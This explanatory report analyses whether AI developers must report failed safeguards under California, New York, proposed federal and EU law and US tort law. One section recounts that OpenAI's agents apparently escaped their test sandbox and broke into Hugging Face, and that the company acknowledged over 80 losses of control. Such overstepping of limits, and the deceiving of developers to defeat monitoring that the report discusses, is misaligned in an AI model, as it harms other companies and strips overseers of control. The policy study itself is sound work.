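An early dispute shows how uncertain that can be. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company said the extra safeguards were needed only for models that could also act independently over long periods, and that its tests suggested this one could not. OpenAI conceded that its framework's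 wording was "ambiguous". Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said it did not look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

The Midas Project could make its accusation because OpenAI had published both the framework and a safety report on the model. Comparing the two documents would not have revealed a classifier that had silently stopped running.

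An employee could tell the attorney general. SB 53 bars companies from retaliating against staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents if those staff have reasonable cause to report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reports and update them monthly on the investigation. An engineer who found a broken classifier would have a clearer claim to protection if the company had made a false statement about it. Otherwise the engineer would have to judge whether the gap posed a specific and substantial danger, and Anthropic, for one, thought its gap had probably not raised real-world risk.

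### What New York removed

The first version of New York's RAISE Act would have made some safeguard failures reportable. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), a copy of the bill the legislature passed in June 2025, defined a "safety incident" to include "the critical failure of any technical or administrative controls". The definition also covered unauthorised use of a frontier model, theft of its weights, and autonomous behaviour that no user had requested. Each of these counted only if it provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", though no injury had to have occurred. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from certain weapons or from crimes an AI committed autonomously.

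Developers would have had to report an incident within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that it had occurred. The bill would also have banned knowingly making materially misleading omissions in or about the documents it required. California's law does not mention such omissions.

Anthropic's gap might have qualified. A classifier that checks none of the traffic it was supposed to check has failed completely, which seems "critical" in the ordinary sense. It is less clear whether the gap provided demonstrable evidence of increased risk. A regulator could point to the number of poorly vetted contractors with unfiltered access, and Anthropic could point to the reassuring results of its transcript search. The vendor workers' misuse of an API key fits the "unauthorised use" category better, but it would have raised the same question about risk.

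Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, lists four kinds of incident in the final law that closely follow California's. Failed controls and unauthorised use no longer count as incidents, and stolen weights or loss of control count only if they cause death or bodily injury. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

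The main argument for the change was consistency between states. Hochul presented the law as building on California's so that leading technology states would share one benchmark. A developer that operates in both states can now train its staff on one definition of an incident. The old wording was also vague enough that companies might have disagreed for years about which failures were "critical".

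Supporters of the first version can reply that New York could have clarified the category's wording instead of removing it. The NRC's rule on seriously degraded nuclear barriers suggests that examples and limits set in advance can make such a category workable. New York gave up early warning of failed safeguards for a common definition, which seems a poor trade if reporting is meant to prevent catastrophes.

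The final law keeps the 72-hour deadline, and reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. That office may issue rules, including "additional reporting or publication requirements to facilitate safety and transparency". The office might use this power to ask about failed safeguards, although a developer could object that the legislature deliberately removed them from the bill. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it required no reports as of December 2026.

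### OpenAI's models attack another company

To measure its models' full hacking ability in a July 2026 test, OpenAI deliberately switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The models went beyond the test and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. About 700 AI agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to California's account in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and later said the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

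Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI identified its own models as the attackers on 21 July.

This event was much more serious than the classifier gap. It harmed another company, and the developer had plainly lost control of its models. But nobody died or suffered bodily injury, so the loss of control did not qualify under SB 53. The damage was apparently far below $1 billion, so the event was not the kind of catastrophe the law describes.

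Only the deception rule leaves real doubt. SB 53's exclusion for testing appears only in that rule and covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI was testing hacking. The company may have had to report within 15 days if the agents also deceived it to defeat its monitoring, and did so in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It did not have to report if they got past its controls without deceiving anyone.

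OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway, and a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considered the law strong but the work unfinished. California requires companies to reveal data breaches, so the victim of an AI attack may have a duty to inform the public even when the AI's developer has no such duty.

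A duty to report every disabled filter would probably have achieved little here. Companies must turn filters off to measure what their models can do, and a regulator notified of every test would soon stop reading the notices. A notice would have been more useful when the remaining protection, OpenAI's containment of the models, first showed signs of failing. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI missed or ignored evidence that its agents were already outside the testing environment and misusing other people's resources. If that is true, a rule requiring companies to report any loss of control, with a deadline based on when they should have known about it, might have prompted a report before the attack.

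### Eighty incidents, 27 of them public

California is suing the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. SB 53 isn't listed on the complaint's title page, but the unfair competition law bans "unlawful" business practices, so a claim under it can rest on breaches of other statutes. The state argues that OpenAI misled the public by promising robust monitoring and secure test environments while failing to follow its own internal policies. This resembles the indirect route in SB 53 but relies on older laws that apply to businesses generally.

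The number of incidents is the most revealing part of the case for disclosure. Xinhua reports the state's allegation that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. The attorney general's office learned the total through an investigation in which it had served a subpoena on 30 September, and it says OpenAI still refuses to give details of every incident. The state might never have asked if there had not been an attack too conspicuous to ignore. Some of the incidents may have been trivial, since the complaint's opening does not grade them.

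OpenAI disputes that it is secretive. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misbehaving agents. OpenAI's openness about the Hugging Face attack counts in its favour, particularly because SB 53 probably did not require it. A court has yet to decide the state's claims.

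The state wants court orders changing OpenAI's practices, any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of 15 states that is also seeking answers about the attack. Officials have to seek this information afterwards because no law required the company to provide it at the time.

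### Would a federal law cover failed safeguards?

The most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced on 23 July 2026 with bipartisan support, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) starts from California's four kinds of incident but removes the injury requirement for unauthorised access to a model's weights and for loss of control of a model. Both would be reportable within 72 hours. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, points out that three of the four triggers therefore require no harm.

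Under this bill, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face attack and presumably most of its 80 other losses of control. A federal office could handle 80 reports from one company. Anthropic probably still would not have had to report its classifier gap, because a model without a filter is not out of control in the ordinary sense, and the bill does not define the phrase.

But another provision of the bill might cover the gap. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed outside verifier to assess its protections. After each assessment, the developer would tell the government how it was responding to the findings. The verifier would have to notify the government within seven days if it later determined, based on new information, that a statement in that response was no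 longer accurate. It would have the same duty if an earlier finding of adequate protections was no longer valid.

This is close to a condition trigger, because the verifier compares the safeguards with an earlier account of them and need not wait for an injury. It also gives the decision to someone other than the company. But the seven days start only when the verifier makes a determination, which is a weakness. The bill gives the verifier access to records "upon request", so a verifier who had not thought to ask about contractor platforms might have missed the same gap Anthropic did. The bill also requires developers to publish redacted copies of regular assessments, but not of these urgent reports.

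The bill's annual audits would be a slower check. Every large developer, defined in the bill as one with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire an independent auditor to describe material deviations from its framework. The developer would then publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the results. Such an audit could have revealed an eleven-month gap, but a week-long fault might leave little trace.

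| | California SB 53 | New York, June 2025 text | New York, final law | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Replaced | In force from 1 January 2027 | Not enacted |
| Safeguard fails by accident, no injury | Not reportable | Reportable if the failure is critical and demonstrably raises the risk of critical harm | Not reportable, unless new rules add it | Probably not an incident, but a verifier might have to report it |
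| Developer loses control of a model, no injury | Reportable only if the model deceives the developer and shows materially higher catastrophic risk | Reportable if it demonstrably raises the risk of critical harm | Reportable only if the model deceives the developer and shows materially higher catastrophic risk | Reportable |
| Usual deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from knowledge or reasonable belief | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
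| Maximum penalty for failing to report | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation per day |

Two other proposals could change these duties. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), drafted in June, would require incident reports to the Secretary of Commerce, who would have 180 days to designate the models and companies the act covers. Anthropic has circulated its own bill in Congress and said in October that it would revise part of the wording, so any duties in that draft are provisional.

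### Preemption

Federal law can preempt, or override, state law. In June 2026, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan released a broader draft that would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026; Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The FRONTIER Act grew out of that package, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026).

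Its supporters want to avoid differing state rules. For incident reporting, California and New York have already removed much of the difference by adopting nearly the same definition, though their deadlines differ. A national rule could improve on both if it covered losses of control that cause no injury. But if it omitted failed safeguards and blocked state laws, New York's new office could not require those reports through its own rules, and California could not add the category that New York dropped.

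Congress could set a national minimum without displacing the states. The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general opt in to receive incident reports and sue over violations. California's law lets its Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a future federal reporting rule if the rule is at least substantially equivalent to the state's. New York's law also allows this, but according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, developers that choose this option must send the state copies of their federal incident reports.

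## Must an AI provider tell a European regulator?

Unlike the California and New York laws, the EU's AI Act requires a company to fix a high-risk AI system and tell its customers if the company has reason to think the system no longer meets the Act's requirements, even if nobody has been hurt. But this rule, Article 20, will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. As of December 2026, only developers of the most capable general-purpose models clearly have to report incidents, and mostly only after harm has occurred. Many of these developers have also signed a voluntary code, promising to tell a regulator if their case for a model's safety no longer holds.

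### What the EU has postponed

Under the Act, a "provider" is the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name. A system can be high-risk because it is used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, or because it is part of certain regulated products, such as many medical devices. Most rules for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards were late and some countries had not yet set up their authorities.

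Holistic AI's *Article 113* gives the amended dates.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Developers of the most capable general-purpose models report serious incidents (Article 55) | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| Providers of high-risk systems report serious incidents (Article 73) | 2 August 2026 on paper |
| Ban on supplying AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material, if it lacks adequate safeguards (Article 5) | 2 December 2026 |
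| Providers and deployers respond to faults in systems listed in Annex III, such as hiring tools (Articles 20 and 26) | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A provider probably has nothing to report under Article 73 yet, although the Omnibus does not state this directly. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 73 itself, but the article binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The amended Article 111 also exempts high-risk systems already on the market from everything in the Act except its bans, until the provider significantly changes their design after the high-risk rules begin.

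Under the exemption, a company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling it to private employers without these duties for as long as it leaves the design unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption gives companies a reason to launch early, and perhaps to delay a redesign that would improve a safeguard.

The ban on sexual images took effect on 2 December 2026 and also covers older systems. It applies to any system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent them and to correct reported misuse. After the Grok images of January 2026, a company has a strong reason to repair a broken image filter quickly, but the ban does not require it to tell anyone that the filter broke.

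### A malfunction has to lead to harm

Under Article 3(49) of the Act, a malfunction of an AI system, or another incident involving one, is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these results:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

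A broken safeguard is a malfunction in the ordinary sense, but it becomes a serious incident only after it has led to one of these results. EU medical device law also covers malfunctions that *might have led* to a death, but the AI Act has no equivalent wording.

The word "indirectly" helps once harm has occurred. If an AI tool misreads a scan and a doctor who relies on it chooses the wrong treatment, the tool has indirectly led to the harm. Failed safeguards usually cause harm indirectly too, as when a broken monitor lets through something that injures someone. Without that word, a provider could blame every injury on the user or the model rather than the missing safeguard.

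The item on fundamental rights does not require a physical injury. If a hiring tool unlawfully rejects women, that is a serious incident, though it would not count under SB 53.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, a provider must report an incident to the authority in the country where it occurred as soon as the provider establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The provider must report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, or within 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure. It may submit an incomplete report first and complete it later.

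"Reasonable likelihood" here refers to whether the system caused a harm that has already occurred. A provider can't wait for proof that its system contributed to a death before reporting it, but it doesn't have to report that its system could easily have caused a death when none occurred.

The two-day limit also covers a "widespread infringement", which the Act defines to include unlawful conduct that is merely likely to harm people in several countries. In theory, a provider could therefore have to report a fault before it harms anyone. But under Article 73, a widespread infringement shortens the deadline for the ordinary incident report, so a regulator may not read it as creating a separate duty.

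After reporting, the provider must investigate. During the investigation, it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. This could be awkward if restarting a broken filter is the quickest way to study it, since a restart may erase evidence of why it failed.

### Guidance that arrived late

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that many terms in the definition are undefined or vague. The Act does not define "malfunctioning", for example, so it isn't obvious whether a safeguard malfunctions if it was always weaker than its provider believed.

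The Act required the European Commission to publish guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission issued a draft on 26 September, almost eight weeks after the deadline (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026 (*European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*). The Commission still listed the guidance as under preparation in its Omnibus proposal.

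Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* lists early warning for authorities among the draft guidance's purposes for the reporting duty. The duty can warn of a second injury but hardly of the first, because the Act requires a report only when an incident "leads to" harm. Guidance can explain what "indirectly" means, but it cannot remove that requirement.

### Does Article 20 work as a condition trigger?

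Article 20 fills part of this gap. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows that the Omnibus did not change this article. Article 20 applies when a provider considers, or has reason to consider, that a high-risk system it has put on the market does not conform to the Act. The provider must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate. It must also inform the distributors and, where applicable, the deployers.

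A condition triggers this duty, and the phrase "has reason to consider" means a provider can't avoid it by ignoring its own dashboard. The provider must also tell deployers about the fault, even if it doesn't think the fault is dangerous.

A broken safeguard does not always make a system non-conforming. The Act requires a provider to control the risks it has identified, make human oversight possible, and keep the system accurate and robust throughout its life. Losing a safeguard probably breaches the Act if the provider relies on it to meet one of these requirements, but the system may still conform if the safeguard was an extra layer. A provider that describes most of its safeguards as extras would therefore have fewer faults to disclose.

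The provider must tell the authorities only if the system also "presents a risk". The Act borrows this term from EU product law, where it means a potential to harm health, safety or other protected interests beyond what is reasonable and acceptable, so the duty can apply before any harm occurs. Here, though, the duty applies only when the provider "becomes aware" of the risk, not when it has reason to suspect one. The provider is also the first to judge what is acceptable.

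Article 20 requires providers to act "immediately" but sets no deadline in days. It also uses the present tense, referring to a system that "is not in conformity". If a company finds out in June that a filter was off in March but has worked ever since, it could argue that it has nothing left to correct and no duty to notify anyone. The American nuclear rule prevents this argument by expressly covering degraded conditions from the previous three years.

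So Article 20 works well as a condition trigger for warning deployers and less reliably for warning regulators.

### What the deployer has to do

Article 26(5) gives deployers a similar duty. An employer that uses a hiring tool, for example, must monitor it according to the provider's instructions. If the employer has reason to think that using the tool as instructed may present a risk, it must stop using it and, without undue delay, tell the provider or distributor and the authority. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

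This puts the duty to warn on the party that often notices a fault first. But the duty concerns risks from using a system *in accordance with* its instructions, so it doesn't fit a safeguard that the deployer has switched off itself. An employer that violates the instructions by turning off a bias check has probably broken another part of Article 26, but it may not have to report the risk unless a serious incident follows.

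The Omnibus adds a duty for cases where one business turns another's AI system into a high-risk one, for example by adapting a general chatbot to rank job applicants. The original provider must tell the new one about "known limitations and failure modes". The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying in advance that nobody may use its system in that way.

### AI in medical devices

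A medical device containing AI could fall under two sets of incident rules. Article 73(10) of the AI Act avoids most of the overlap by limiting the Act's reports on these devices to breaches of fundamental rights. The manufacturer reports deaths, injuries and near misses under medical device law.

Suppose a program that looks for skin cancer loses accuracy after an update and misses a tumour that a doctor then spots. The manufacturer may have to report this under medical device law because the fault might have led to serious harm. If the program fails mainly on patients with darker skin, and this unlawfully denies them equal treatment, the manufacturer may also have to report it under the AI Act.

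The regulator therefore gets better early warning of harm to patients than of harm to job applicants. It hears about a diagnostic program that nearly caused harm, but Article 73 does not require a report about a hiring tool that nearly discriminated.

### The rule for general-purpose models

Article 55(1)(c) covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must track and document serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the duty covers models released from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it for the first year. Developers have until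 August 2027 to comply for models released earlier. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, compared with California's $1 million for a large developer.

No equivalent of Article 20 applies to these developers. A separate part of Article 55 requires them to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a long outage might break the law, but the article does not expressly require them to report the breach.

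Many consumer chatbots fall outside both sets of rules. A companion app is not normally high-risk, and a small company that builds one on another company's model is not the model's developer. If the app's crisis response fails, the small company will often have no duty to report it under the AI Act, even if a user dies. The model's developer may have to report the death if it learns of it.

### Deadlines in the Code of Practice

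The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns Article 55 into more specific commitments. The code is voluntary, and following it is one way for a developer to show that it complies with the Act. Its deadlines start when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident, and they apply even if the developer only suspects with reasonable likelihood that the model caused the harm.

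| What happened | High-risk systems (Article 73) | General-purpose models (code) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | No separate category | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |
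| Safeguard fails, no harm | No incident report | No incident report |

The first report describes the harm, the chain of events and the developer's response. Until the incident is resolved, the developer sends an update at least every four weeks. A final report is due within 60 days of resolution and must analyze the causes, including any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. The Commission has also published a reporting template for these models, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

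The code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. However, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from the law firm act legal, says this principle may not hold in practice.

The five-day category could cover events that American state laws miss. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI, which has signed the code, identified its own models as the Hugging Face attackers. If the code applied to that attack, a first report was due by 26 July, even though nobody had been injured. But the code also adopts the Act's definition of a serious incident, which does not mention cybersecurity. A developer could argue that it need not report a breach until the breach also causes one of the four listed results. Because the code lists breaches separately, it probably requires developers to report them even without such a result, but the text does not settle the point.

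### When the case for safety no longer holds

The code's incident rules don't cover a disabled classifier that has done no harm, but its rules on Model Reports may. In a Model Report, which is due by the time a model is released, the developer explains to the AI Office why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. Under Measure 7.6, the developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting those risks "has been materially undermined". The code gives a near miss as one example of what could undermine it.

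This is a condition trigger that uses the developer's own account as its baseline, like Anthropic's promise to report deviations from its Risk Reports. But here the AI Office receives the whole update, with redactions only where national security law requires them.

Measure 7.2 could make the trigger more precise. The developer must list in advance the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would fail, and the occurrence of any of them is a ground for an update. A developer could write that its justification fails if the biological classifier is unavailable for more than 24 hours, which would resemble an entry in an airline's minimum equipment list. But the code does not require anything so specific, and a vaguer list would give the developer more discretion not to report.

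The deadlines are also loose. The developer should finish its update within "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem, and has five business days after its managers approve the update to give it to the AI Office. For its most capable models, a developer must also send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions. One exception applies if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed, which could well be true of a model whose external filter has failed.

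The word "materially" raises a further difficulty. Measure 4.1 calls for a safety margin that allows for safeguards being "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". This is good engineering advice, but it gives a developer an argument against reporting. If the developer's original case already allowed for a classifier being off sometimes, a short outage may not undermine that case. The argument weakens the longer the outage lasts and the more people could have used the model during it.

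Measure 1.3 requires a developer to reassess its general safety framework if safeguards "have become or are likely to become materially less effective" and this materially undermines the framework or the developer's adherence to it. The assessment must cover any failures to follow the framework and why they happened. But the code requires the developer to send the AI Office only the framework and its updates, so the most candid account of a failure could stay inside the company unless the AI Office asks for the assessment.

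### Who has signed

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains all the commitments described here. Several signatories probably have no model advanced enough for that chapter to apply.

Meta has not signed the code. According to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025), Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. His second claim is at least partly right about Model Reports, which Article 55 does not mention. Meta must still comply with Article 55 for any model the article covers, but it can choose another way to show compliance.

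### Two safeguards off for two weeks

Suppose that two companies each lose a safeguard on 1 March 2028, discover the fault on 15 March and repair it that day.

The first company sells a hiring tool, launched in January 2028, that scores job applicants. A bias check normally compares the results for men and women and holds them for human review if the gap is large. During the outage, the tool scored 1,000 men and 1,000 women and recommended 300 of the men and 200 of the women.

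The company relied on the check to control a risk of discrimination, so it had reason on 15 March to think the tool did not conform to the Act. Under Article 20, it must tell the employers immediately. They can then reconsider the women the tool rejected, perhaps before filling the jobs.

The gap alone does not prove discrimination, because the men may have had more relevant experience. If the company concludes on 22 March that the tool unlawfully penalised career breaks, that is a serious incident, and a report is due immediately and by 6 April at the latest. The authority might argue that the company should have recognised the incident when it saw the gap on 15 March, which would move the deadline to 30 March. If a developer such as Google had built the tool on its own model, the report would go to the AI Office instead of a national authority.

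If the tool had instead recommended men and women at the same rate, there would probably be no serious incident. The company would still have to tell the employers. It would have to tell the authority only if it was aware that the tool presented an unacceptable risk while the check was off, and it could use the equal rates to argue that the tool presented no such risk.

The second company offers a general-purpose model, and its broken safeguard is a classifier meant to block help with biological weapons. The company searches two weeks of conversations and finds no misuse, so it has no incident to report. It must then decide whether the outage materially undermined its Model Report. If the company decides that it did, and approves an update on 5 April, the AI Office receives the update by 12 April, four weeks after the discovery. If the company decides that its safety margin covered the outage,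 it may never tell the AI Office.

The provider of a hiring tool has a firmer duty to disclose than the provider of a general-purpose model, even though a biological weapon could kill far more people than a biased hiring tool could harm. This is partly because lawmakers had product safety rules to copy for high-risk systems and much less to copy for general-purpose models.

Anthropic's eleven-month classifier gap is a stronger case for an update than this two-week one. The code defines "use" of a model as use by the developer or anyone else, so it avoids the uncertainty in California about whether contractors count. Anthropic also raised its published risk rating because of the gap, which makes it hard to argue that the change was immaterial. The company could still argue that the risk remained acceptable.

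Anthropic may well have sent the AI Office an update in the spring of 2026. Outsiders can't tell, because developers only have to publish a summary of a Model Report and its updates, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may also leave out anything that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information.

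## Are users and business customers owed a warning of their own?

A report to a regulator does not warn the people who rely on the safeguard. California exempts its incident reports from public records law, and the EU's AI Office can receive an updated Model Report that the public never sees. If a companion chatbot's response to suicidal users stops working on a Monday and the company tells only a regulator, a teenager who opens the app on Tuesday won't know to act differently.

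Under European data protection law, a company that suffers a serious data breach must tell the regulator, and if the breach puts people at high risk, it must also tell those people. Neither the US nor the EU has a similar general duty for failed AI safeguards, but several older laws may require a direct warning in some cases.

### Warning customers after the sale

American tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, sometimes requires a company to warn customers about a danger it discovers after selling a product. The best-known version of this post-sale duty to warn is section 10 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute published in 1998. Under the general rule, as the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire sets it out, a seller is liable for harm caused by its failure to warn if a reasonable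 person in its position would have given a warning. Section 10 says a reasonable seller would do so if four conditions hold:

1. The seller knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm to people or property.
2. The seller can identify the people it might warn, and can reasonably assume that they don't know about the risk.
3. The seller can get a warning to them effectively, and they can act on it.
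4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning.

Iowa's highest court adopted this test in a 1999 case about a farm cultivator. According to LexPlug's summary of the decision, *Lovick v. Wil-Rich*, the court ruled that a judge can't just ask jurors whether the manufacturer acted reasonably, because a manufacturer faces special burdens after selling a product. For example, it may not know who owns an old cultivator.

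A chatbot company has fewer of these burdens. Suppose a companion app has a million weekly users, and on 3 June the company's tests confirm that, since a recent update, the app stops offering a crisis line once a conversation passes 20 messages.

The company knows about the fault from 3 June. A court deciding whether the risk is substantial might consider OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, about 1,500 of the app's users would have such conversations each week. Many of them would never reach the twentieth message, and nobody knows how many a crisis line would help, but a jury could easily find the risk substantial.

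The second condition is also easy to meet, because the company can show a message to everyone who opens the app. Users would not learn from a general admission, such as OpenAI's statement on long conversations, that this app's crisis response had stopped working, although the company could argue that they already knew about the risk from such admissions.

The third condition is harder to meet, because a person in a suicidal crisis may not be able to act on a notice. A message saying only that "some safety features are degraded" would be nearly useless to them. But the notice can include the crisis line's number, which is part of what the broken safeguard was supposed to provide. The company can also write to parents whose accounts are linked to a child's.

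Finally, an in-app message costs very little. A court is unlikely to give much weight to any worry the company has about alarming people or losing customers when the risk is suicide. The app therefore probably meets all four conditions.

A failed bioweapons classifier probably would not meet Section 10's conditions for a warning, because the company can't identify the potential victims or tell them anything useful to do. Section 10 therefore favours direct warnings more when the failed safeguard protects users than when it protects third parties, although its drafters were not thinking about AI.

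The duty to warn arises from the product's condition, but a user can usually enforce it only after suffering harm. If the company repairs the app on 1 July and nobody has been injured, nobody can claim damages for the four weeks without a warning. An injured user would also have to show that a warning would have made a difference.

### Courts disagree about the duty

New Jersey's product liability statute covers dangers that a manufacturer discovers or reasonably should discover after the product leaves its control, according to *After The Sale*, an article by the law firm Riker Danzig. The federal court in New Hampshire found no binding state precedent on the question but did not think this necessarily ruled out a claim. A Pennsylvania appeals court declined to adopt section 10 for products that were sound when sold. Under the Pennsylvania approach, a company might owe no warning about a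 chatbot that worked at launch and broke in a later update.

In *Great N. Ins. Co. v. Honeywell Int'l, Inc.* (2018), Minnesota's highest court ruled that McMillan, which made the motor inside a ventilator, had no post-sale duty to warn the ventilator's users of a potential fire hazard. A developer whose model runs inside another company's app could argue that it likewise has no duty to warn the app's users. Its position is weaker than McMillan's if every conversation passes through the developer's servers, because it can then detect faults and contact the app's maker long after the sale.

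### Is a chatbot a product?

Section 10 applies only to products. The Restatement defines these mainly as physical objects but includes other things that people distribute and use in a similar way. It excludes services. A chatbot is like a product in that a company offers much the same thing to millions of people, but the company also runs it continuously on its own computers, which is more like a service.

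The most important early ruling came in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case about a teenager who died by suicide after using the Character.AI app. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes the judge's conclusion that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Under this distinction, a crisis classifier that has stopped running looks like a defect, while a message that romanticises death might count as expression.

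Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling decided. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (January 2026) says the ruling left the product question open. The case settled before the court reached the merits, so the ruling has limited weight either way.

Free speech is another obstacle. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* argues that the First Amendment protects what chatbots say, which would defeat most injury claims. At an early stage of *Garcia*, the judge was "not prepared to hold" that the app's output was speech. A claim about a missing warning may be easier to defend than a claim about the chatbot's words, because it concerns what the company failed to tell users about its own software.

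If courts decide that a chatbot is a service, section 10 won't apply, but ordinary negligence law might still require a warning. The company provides the service again each time someone opens the app, so a user could argue that a company which knew of the fault on 3 June and let people chat on 4 June was providing a faulty service that day. This argument doesn't need a special rule about warnings after a sale.

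### The cases against OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents brought two failure-to-warn claims in *Raine v. OpenAI*, one for negligence and one for strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness. OpenAI responded in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and did not cause his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). This defence shows why causation will be difficult to prove in cases about a weakened safeguard. The logs may contain many correct referrals as well as the failures, and the court must decide what a warning about the failures would have changed.

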